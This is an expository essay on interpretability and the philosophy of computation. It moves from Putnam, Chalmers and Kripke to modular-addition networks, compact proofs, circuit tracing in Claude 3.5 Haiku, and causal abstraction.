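The small networks illustrate the demand. The claim was that one hidden unit handles positive numbers, the other handles negative ones, and the network adds the results. No input to the four-weight network activates both hidden units, but a researcher can give it the input 3 and force the second hidden unit to 5. The claim implies that the output will then be 3 + 5 = 8, and it is. The same intervention on the other network gives 6 + 5 − 10 = 1, so the claim is false of that network.

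In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending a weaker result, that every open system follows the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period. This could matter a great deal to someone who thinks consciousness depends only on what actually happens in a brain. It matters much less here, because people want to know a network's mechanism largely to predict what it will do with new inputs.

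Chalmers leaves two problems open. First, enormous systems that meet his conditions without really implementing the computation are still logically possible, and he thinks they shouldn't count as implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but says it isn't obvious how to spell this out. Second, he worries that requiring a separate physical region for each part of the computation's state is too strict, since computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place as space becomes free.

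The second worry is the serious one for neural networks. If the values in a network's algorithm are spread over shared units, as in some of the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a strict rule requiring separate regions for them would exclude the right algorithm. But if any mapping is allowed, Chalmers's extra structure no longer rules out the fake implementations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate his reply for networks in terms of matching interventions, and they too have to ask which mappings to allow.

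### One device, two functions

Even a genuine implementation may not determine what a system computes. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Its output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

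| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes AND if high voltage means true, and OR if it means false. Both readings correctly describe every possible transition, including those that don't occur, so Chalmers's test can't distinguish between them.

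This is a much milder problem than Putnam's. Fresco and colleagues stress that the table of voltages is a scientific hypothesis that measurements could refute, so nobody is free to choose it. Swapping the labels also doesn't always produce a new function. A gate that turns true into false and false into true computes negation under either labeling.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this freedom to choose what the states mean from the freedom to choose which physical states to group together. They imagine a device with three voltage bands. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and in the middle band otherwise. If high means true and low means false, counting middle voltages as low makes the output true when exactly one input is true. Counting them as high makes the output true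 when at least one input is true. Both descriptions are accurate, but each ignores a different distinction between voltages.

Numbers can be reinterpreted as freely as truth values. Suppose a device adds, and we read each number x in it as 2^x. Then 2 + 3 = 5 stands for 4 × 8 = 32, and the adder counts as a multiplier. Slide rules multiply this way, by adding lengths marked on a logarithmic scale.

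The absolute-value network can be reinterpreted too. If each number x stands for 2^x, the network computes the larger of a number and its reciprocal. For example, an input of −3 stands for 1/8, and the output of 3 stands for 8. No experiment on the network could show that this reading is wrong and the usual one right, because the weights, the activations and the effects of every intervention are the same under both.

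Philosophers disagree about whether anything further determines which computation a system really performs. Oron Shagrir thinks it depends on what the system's states represent, a view he discusses at length in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022). Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to how the system interacts with its surroundings, and others to what the scientist is trying to explain. Joe Dewhurst relies only on physical properties such as voltages, but Fresco and colleagues point out that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, which is hard to believe. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several computations and does not find this alarming.

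Chalmers's attitude seems right for facts about mechanism. The gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, whichever label anyone prefers. What the states stand for is a separate question. In a language model, the program that turns text into tokens determines what the numbers at the input and output stand for, but nothing comparable determines what the units in between stand for.

### When is a machine making a mistake?

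Saul Kripke raised a different doubt in a long footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript. A calculator that seems to multiply has limited memory, so it can't give the product of every pair of numbers. It can be described as an imperfect version of an ideal machine that can, and equally as an imperfect version of other ideal machines. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If the limit is high enough, no calculator will ever receive an input for which multiplication and nultiplication differ.

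According to Kripke, it begs the question to say that the calculator would give the product if it never malfunctioned. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, so identifying a malfunction requires already knowing which program the machine is meant to run. An answer of zero for two gigantic numbers is a fault in a multiplier but correct for a nultiplier. The designers' intentions settle which program a real calculator is meant to run, but Kripke thinks physical properties alone wouldn't settle this for a calculator that had fallen from the sky.

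Edward Stabler argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the standard account of computing a function can meet Kripke's criticism without circularity. One might, for example, define normal working in physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and voltages, before asking what the machine computes. This would deal with ordinary breakdowns, but it is less clear that it would deal with limited memory, because a cool, undamaged calculator still runs out of space.

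Consider a network that has added correctly on every pair of inputs anyone has tried. Suppose that all the inputs were positive and none of the sums was above 1,000. The network might be

ReLU(x + y)

or it might be

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1000)

Both are correct on every test so far, but for 600 and 700 the first outputs 1,300 and the second outputs 1,300 − 300 = 1,000. Anyone who has the weights can tell which network it is because, unlike with a calculator from the sky, the weights and architecture define a function exactly, for inputs of any size.

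A computer may compute a slightly different function, because it rounds. The usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers cannot represent 16,777,217, so even the first network outputs 16,777,216 when asked to add 16,777,216 and 1. But the weights and the rounding rules together still determine exactly one correct output for each input. If an overheated chip produces something else, it has departed from that function. Kripke could point out that this assumes the chip is running those weights. It does, but engineers settled which weights the chip runs when they loaded the file.

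The weights don't determine what the network is *meant* to compute. *Computational Intention* distinguishes the content of a specification from the act of treating it as a specification. The second network makes a mistake on 600 and 700 if its designers wanted addition, but the same weights are correct throughout if they wanted a meter that stops at 1,000. If no sum in the training data was above 1,000, the data can't show which function they wanted, because both have a loss of zero.

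This is a bigger problem inside a network, where nobody intended anything in particular. Suppose the unit that seems to track quotation also becomes active after the apostrophe in "'tis". It might be a quotation detector that sometimes makes mistakes, or a detector of a broader category that is working perfectly. The weights determine exactly when the unit is active, but if Kripke is right, they don't by themselves determine which activations are errors.

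*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) goes further, arguing that a thing's physical properties alone can never make it objectively follow a mathematical rule. Even if this is right, the outputs for 600 and 700 would not change. We would only have to stop saying that the weights make one network a good adder and the other a bad one.

### Patterns nobody has noticed

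Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a middle position on beliefs, which some philosophers regard as definite things inside the head and others as a useful fiction. He suggested that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in less space than a complete listing would take, whether or not anyone has come up with that description.

Listing the colours of 1,000 black and white dots in a strip takes 1,000 bits, one for each dot. If runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, a program that prints the strip might take 50 bits. If ten of the dots are the wrong colour, adding a list of their positions, at 10 bits each, brings the description to only about 150 bits.

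If 100 dots are wrong, the same method takes 1,050 bits, more than listing every dot would take. The pattern is still there, because a cleverer code can specify the 100 exceptions in about 470 bits, for a total of around 520. This shorter description exists even if everyone has tried only the obvious method. But if each dot has an even chance of being wrong, there is almost certainly no description shorter than the list.

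Putnam's rock fails Dennett's test because the automaton doesn't shorten the description of the rock. Over 1,000 minutes, the repeating labels A, B, C are easy to summarise, but the key matching physical states to labels has 1,000 entries and needs another for each further minute. By contrast, the formula for the absolute-value network fits on one line, while a table of its outputs for every 32-bit input would fill about 17 gigabytes.

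Telling the two absolute-value networks apart requires data on their hidden activations, and preferably on what happens when someone changes those activations. With that data, a description that fits one network will need a correction for almost every input to the other.

A pattern can pass Dennett's test for being real without being intelligible. No one could ever store a table of a language model's outputs for all 10^47 possible ten-token inputs, while the model's weights fit on a few disks. The weights are an extremely short description of that table, so the pattern they describe passes the test. But people want a description much shorter than the weights, and the test doesn't guarantee that one exists.

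Several patterns can also pass. A different strip of 1,000 dots might fit either a 150-bit rule with 20 exceptions or a 50-bit rule with 30 exceptions. Both descriptions take 350 bits, and they may give different predictions for the next dot. Dennett accepted that such cases can exist, and that no deeper fact then makes one pattern the true one. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, so changing the language can easily change which of two short descriptions is shorter.

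In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They think researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. One of their reasons is that mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms, as ion channels are inside a neuron. This nesting is a reason to expect many true descriptions of a network, but not a reason to doubt their truth.

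Rival descriptions are more troubling when they conflict, but we can test a network in ways we can't test a strip of dots. If two descriptions imply different behavior, we can run the network on a new input, or change an activation, and see what it does. These experiments can't decide between descriptions that match on everything the network does and would do, such as the AND and OR readings of the gate.

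### Which facts are at risk?

The objection that any computation can be read into any system doesn't undermine input-output facts, if they are understood as facts about numbers. A chip contains voltages, and reading some of them as 3 requires a convention, so Searle has a point about the chip. But the weights, the architecture and the rules of arithmetic together determine the output for an input of −3, so that output doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

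If Putnam were right, any algorithm with the right outputs would describe a network's mechanism equally well, which would undermine mechanism facts. Requiring the parts to respond correctly to changes avoids this problem, but only for claims that researchers have tested in that way. Someone who watches a network process a few inputs and then labels its activations with the steps of an algorithm may have done no more than Putnam did with the rock. The requirement also offers less protection as the labels get more complicated.

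Facts about what a network's states represent are the most vulnerable to this objection. The gate shows that a complete account of how a system works can leave open what its states stand for, and Kripke's argument suggests that it can also leave open what would count as an error. Claims about content still aren't arbitrary. The weights alone can't establish that a unit tracks quotation, but the claim can be supported by the text the network receives, the training that shaped the unit and how the rest of the network uses it.

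## How is an unknown algorithm recovered from the weights?

The absolute-value network is small enough that anyone can read its mechanism off the formula, but this is hopeless for a network with a few hundred thousand weights. Researchers instead look for a pattern in the numbers, guess an algorithm that would produce it, and test the guess by intervening on the network. The classic example is a network that adds.

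In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the right answer is 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It first replaces each number with an embedding, a list of 128 values learned in training. An attention layer then combines information about the two numbers, in proportions that can depend on the numbers themselves. The result passes through a layer of 512 ReLU units. The last weights turn these units' activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest-scoring one is the network's answer.

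The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the architecture makes 7 more like 8 than like 90, so the network must learn any arithmetic from its training examples.

### Waves in the weights

Early in the project, Tom Lieberum noticed that the network's internals were periodic. A plot of a hidden unit's activation for every pair of inputs shows the same pattern repeating at regular intervals. The researchers measured this periodicity with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles between 0 and 113. There are 56 possible frequencies, and a random list would contain some of each. The trained embeddings contained significant amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network relied on five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

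This is a strong hint, because a cosine and a sine of the same frequency together give a point on a circle, and modular addition is a matter of going round in circles. Nanda and colleagues proposed that, for each frequency k, the network turns a into the angle 2πka/113 by storing the angle's cosine and sine, and does the same for b. It then adds the two angles with identities that many people learn at school:

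cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. No step for taking the remainder is necessary, because 113 steps round the circle lead back to the start.

The method can be worked by hand with 5 in place of 113. Each step is then 72° (taking k = 1), so a = 3 becomes 216° and b = 4 becomes 288°. Their cosines are about −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are about −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give the sum a cosine of about −0.81 and a sine of about 0.59, so its angle is 144°. The candidate c = 2 is also at 144°, so it scores cos 0° = 1. The candidates 1 and 3 are each 72° away and score about 0.31, while 0 and 4 score about −0.81. The highest score is for 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided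 by 5.

With 113 points on the circle, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the runner-up about 0.998, which is probably why the network uses several frequencies. At frequency 14, for example, the runner-up is the number 8 places from the correct answer, but at frequency 35 that number scores about −0.99. If all five of the network's frequencies count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the number 8 places away totals only about 1.4.

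### Taking the waves out

The algorithm would explain the periodic patterns, but something else might too. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, which means deleting part of a network, or replacing it with something simpler, to see what depends on that part.

The intact network had an almost perfect loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

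They did the same with the activations of the hidden units. If the network uses this algorithm, only ten directions in these activations should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas, each using a single frequency. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

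Deleting most of the network's components improves it, probably because they were leftovers that slightly disturbed the scores. The loss was tiny to begin with, so a fall of 70% is a very small change. The algorithm isn't a perfect description of the network, since a sum of five cosines accounts for only 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

The best argument for the account may be that it revealed something about training that the outputs didn't show. Early on, the network got all its training examples right but did badly on other pairs. Around the 10,000th pass through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. From the answers alone, it would seem that the network made no progress for thousands of passes and then suddenly improved.

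Nanda and colleagues measured the loss of saved versions of the network when each used only the five key frequencies. This loss began to fall after about 1,400 passes, long before the answers to unseen pairs improved. The algorithm took shape gradually over the next 8,000 passes, alongside the memorised answers. The sudden improvement came when training removed what the network had memorised. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

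According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely in studies of grokking. They also cite later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, where a circuit is a part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. That theory correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise. However, Nanda and colleagues could choose what to measure only because they already knew the final algorithm, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

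### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some didn't seem to work this way. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock, because working out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1 also amounts to adding angles.

The Clock has to multiply a cosine that depends on a by one that depends on b. An ordinary attention layer can help with this, because how much it takes from each input depends on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with constant attention, which could only add the two embeddings together. These networks learned to add correctly too, apparently with an algorithm nobody had described before.

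This algorithm, the Pizza, finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction is halfway between the two angles, so doubling that direction gives the angle of the sum. For three sums modulo 5 that all equal 2, it works like this:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Doubled | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
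| 1 + 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 144° | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 504°, or 144° | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 144° | 1 | 0.31 |

The directions 72° and 252° lie on one line through the centre, and every pair that sums to 2 has its midpoint on that line. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The Pizza's score for the correct answer is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is smaller when the two numbers are further apart on the circle. If they were exactly opposite, the midpoint would be at the centre and the network would have no direction to double.

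The scores can show which algorithm a network uses, even though the answers can't, as with the two absolute-value networks. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the correct answer varies independently of the difference between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical network with constant attention got 0.17, and one with ordinary attention got 0.85.

A second test compared the gradients for the two embeddings. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on the scores. The gradients were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in the other. Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to a single circle, so that different frequencies could no longer compensate for one another. In the network with constant attention, accuracy then dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b, as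 the Pizza predicts. The Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, and the Clock's about 75%.

Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm. Small changes to the network's width, or to how much its attention could depend on the input, were enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other. So a researcher can't assume that two networks work the same way just because both mastered the same task from the same data.

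### Two algorithms or one?

Neither account explained how the ReLU units double the angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input and confirmed only that the units do so.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for networks with constant attention. Each hidden unit has a preferred direction φ. It is active when the midpoint's direction s is within 90° of φ, and it then adds to the scores of candidates whose angle γ is close to 2φ. If there were infinitely many units, with preferred directions spread evenly round the circle, their total contribution would be

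∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(2φ − γ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − γ)

where the integral runs over all directions. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate's angle is exactly twice the midpoint's direction, so the units together double the angle, although none of them does so alone. A real network has a limited number of units, and each one contributes something like a rectangle under the curve, as in a schoolbook approximation to an integral.

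Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variation in the scores of a supposed Pizza network, while the Pizza's formula explained 86%. Most of the hidden units carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave helps with exactly the pairs that the Pizza handles poorly, those whose midpoint is near the centre. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar companion circles in the embeddings but thought they hardly affected the answers.

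*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types of network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15. 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but a wave of frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 steps and groups the numbers from 0 to 58 almost as their remainders after division by 4 would. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they leave one candidate.

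Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that there were two algorithms. They examined the inputs to the ReLU units in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the inputs to units with the same frequency formed a filled disc, which is what adding the embeddings produces. Under the Clock account, the attention layer would already have placed each sum on the edge of a circle. They also prove that the Clock can't arise if each unit receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* and the two waves have similar statistics, and they report that trained networks almost always meet these conditions. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

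This is awkward for the original account, which had passed all its tests. But the ablations mainly tested which frequencies the network uses and whether it scores candidates by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and the later accounts mostly still include both claims. The accounts differ on how the network gets from two points on a circle to their sum. The early evidence on that question was much weaker, because replacing a hidden unit with a formula for its activation doesn't show how the network computes that activation.

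The revision also doesn't explain the difference between 0.17 and 0.85. Two networks may form the same disc but use it differently in later weights. Whether they then run the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, and someone must decide that before applying a formal test of fit.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

A stricter way to check an explanation is to use it in a proof. Running the absolute-value network on every 32-bit input would prove that it works, but someone who knows what the two hidden units do needs to check only two cases, positive and negative.

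In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure of understanding. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that rely to different degrees on this explanation of how the networks work. Each strategy proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes roughly measures the proof's length.

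| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Attention and copying as separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two are about equally long, and the one that uses an additional fact about the network guarantees twice as much. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tends to be better for networks that fit the explanation more closely.

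With this method, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. The proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible, so a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee or none. Ablation is a less strict test, because it measures the effect of removing the unexplained parts, not how much harm they could do.

But assuming the worst works badly when a proof has to combine several small errors. In these networks, the attention depends on several tables of weights multiplied together. Each table is close to something simple, and treating them all as simple causes only a small error in the product. A proof that does this has to allow for the possibility that the small errors all reinforce each other, so its bound on the error is orders of magnitude too large. Gross and colleagues speculate that there may often be no short, intelligible reason why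 such errors don't build up. If they are right, some facts about why a network works can be true and checkable without having a usable explanation.

Yip and colleagues applied the method to their account of the Pizza algorithm. Without running every input, they proved that the sum over hidden units differs from the ideal integral by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error is between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the account captures something real. But the bound is more than ten times too large, so much is still missing from the account, even though many researchers thought they understood this network.

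Researchers can also use proofs to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that learned to combine rearrangements of four or five objects. It converts its own explanation and earlier ones into guarantees on the networks' accuracy, and argues that the earlier ones don't fully explain what the networks do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward explanations that are both accurate and simple, qualities people otherwise tend to judge by intuition.

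So far, people have had to write such proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as sums of a few recurring patterns. The method was tested on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. It gives meaningful bounds for one layer of hidden units at a time, but across the whole model the errors build up again and the bounds become too loose to guarantee anything.

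*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a more modest guarantee. Its algorithms search an image-processing network for a circuit and prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas most methods check only a sample. The proof doesn't explain what the circuit does, but it ensures that anyone trying to explain it is studying a part that behaves like the full network in that region.

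### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Nobody has a proof of this kind for a model in everyday use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead tried to trace individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for producing attribution graphs. A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the model's layers of hidden units. The substitute has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features are patterns of activation that often seem to stand for one property of the text. The researchers label a feature by looking at passages that activate it.

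They then run the model on one prompt. The substitute never matches the original exactly, so they add correction terms for the difference and copy the attention from the original run. Holding the corrections and attention fixed, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They draw this as a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows. They delete the weakest points and arrows and group similar features by hand.

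The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by intervening on the original model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the original model's answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

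For "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed two parallel pathways. In the approximate one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 fed into a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which used only last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 fed into one for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The second pathway also does modular addition, since adding last digits is addition modulo 10, but Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use a memorised table instead of angles. The table's feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in settings that don't look like sums, such as a citation where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting the volumes from 1959 gives 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

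Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Children learn this method at school, but there was no sign of it in the graph, which had the same features whether the sum came up in conversation or stood alone. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training rewarded correct sums. A model could therefore easily describe a method it doesn't use. One wrong explanation doesn't show that a model's reports about itself are never useful, but this one would have misled anyone who relied on it alone.

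The examples are also favourable ones. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A chain of steps in the substitute may not exist in the original model. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they leave out any effect a feature has by changing what the model attends to. The researchers found such an effect when they traced how the model gets from "small" to its opposite.

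Researchers outside Anthropic have also used the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies it to a mechanism that people already understood, so the graph can be checked against what was known.

Researchers could check all 12,769 pairs with the small transformer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the nearest equivalent was plotting each addition feature's activity over the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These plots show when a feature is active, but they can't show that the same two pathways produce every answer.

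## When is an algorithm the one the network uses?

The Clock account of modular addition passed every test its discoverers tried, but later researchers concluded that the network combines its two inputs differently. Settling such a dispute requires a criterion for when an algorithm is the one a network uses. The most developed criterion is causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always have matching effects.

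### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and someone claims that it first adds a and b and then adds c. If the claim is true, some part of the network should hold a + b. To test this, a researcher can run the network on two inputs and copy that part's activation from one run into the other.

Suppose the first input is 1, 2, 3, which adds up to 6, and the second is 4, 5, 6, which adds up to 15. Replacing the first input's a + b (3) with the second's (9) leaves c at 3, so the algorithm's total becomes 12. If the claim is right, the network should also output 12 after the swap.

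Here are two networks that could be tested in this way. Each has two hidden units, p and q, and outputs p + q:

| What the units hold | Output for 1, 2, 3 | Output after copying p from 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| p = a + b, q = c | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| p = a, q = b + c | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Both networks add correctly, but the claim that p holds a + b is true only of the one that outputs 12.

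Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. It is 100% for the network with p = a + b. For the other network, the answers agree only if the two inputs have the same b, so the accuracy over all pairs of inputs is 10%. With larger networks, researchers have to estimate the accuracy from a sample of swaps. They also have to allow for chance, because if a task has only two possible answers, a worthless claim will usually score about 50%.

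Trained networks rarely keep each value in a unit of its own. Suppose the two units hold mixtures instead, and have no ReLU:

p = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

q = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c

output = 1.4p + 0.2q

The output is still a + b + c. But copying p gives 14.4 and copying q gives 6.6, so neither unit alone holds a + b. The two units hold it together, because 0.6p + 0.8q equals a + b, and 0.8p − 0.6q equals c. A researcher can convert p and q into a + b and c, swap only a + b, and convert back. This gives p = 7.8 and q = 5.4, and the output is 12.

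This conversion is an alignment map, a function that matches parts of a network's activations to variables of an algorithm. It must be reversible, so that the researcher can turn the altered quantities back into activations. Nobody knows the right map for a trained network in advance. A common method, distributed alignment search, starts with a candidate algorithm and uses gradient descent to find a map under which the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. This is efficient, but it trains the map to make the candidate algorithm look right.

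### What it takes to implement an algorithm

In their account of implementation, Geiger and colleagues treat both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the system L if there is a translation τ from the system's states to the algorithm's, and a translation ω from interventions on the system to interventions on the algorithm, such that

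τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. In words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and translates the result, or translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

The translation can have two stages, in which a researcher first redescribes the activations with any reversible function, as with the mixtures above, and then groups the new variables and ignores some differences between their values. Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system in this sense, a principle they call "no computation without abstraction".

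They illustrate grouping with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching items or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues build a small network for this task in which two hidden units receive the first pair:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

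These two units are the two halves of the absolute-value network again. Both are zero if the items match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. So the variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to the two units having equal activations. When researchers trained a network on the task instead of building one by hand, they could find the algorithm only after rotating the space of activations.

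This account rules out Putnam's rock for the reason Chalmers gave, which is that the match must also hold under changes. But Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible function, and some give strange results.

Another network for adding three numbers computes p = a + b and q = a + b + c, and outputs q. Nothing connects p to the output, so it seems wrong to say that the network gets its total by adding c to p. But p and q can be reversibly converted into a + b, which is p, and c, which is q − p. To swap in a new a + b of 9 while keeping c at 3, the researcher has to set p to 9 and q to 12. The output is then 12, as the algorithm requires, and every other swap works just as well. The accuracy is 100% because converting back to activations writes the new total into q, which the output copies.

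Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit for the pairs task with the same peculiarity. It meets their definition of implementing the algorithm, but they admit that one might strongly feel that it doesn't implement it. A stricter rule that only allows the map to rotate the activations would exclude my example with p and q, because no swap would then give the algorithm's answer every time. So whether this network counts as first adding a and b depends on which maps are allowed.

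### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If any reversible map is allowed, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as the possible texts can, even if the list never ends.
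- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in a suitable order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The theorem is close to Putnam's claim that a system implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour, even though it applies to a definition meant to be much stricter than his.

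In outline, the proof uses the fact that each input produces different activations, so the input can be worked out from the activations in any layer. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore calculate the value the algorithm would have at that stage and put it in one slot, while keeping the remaining information in the spare slot. A swap often produces a combination of slots that no ordinary run produces. The conversion back must assign some activations to this combination, and whoever constructs the map can choose activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. There are always enough suitable activations, because the combinations can be listed while the activations fill a continuous region.

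In effect, the map already contains the right answer for each swap. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

The assumptions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different activations for different inputs. Some networks fail this condition, such as those that collapsed in training, but people rarely want to interpret a network that has lost all information about its input.

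### Perfect scores on untrained models

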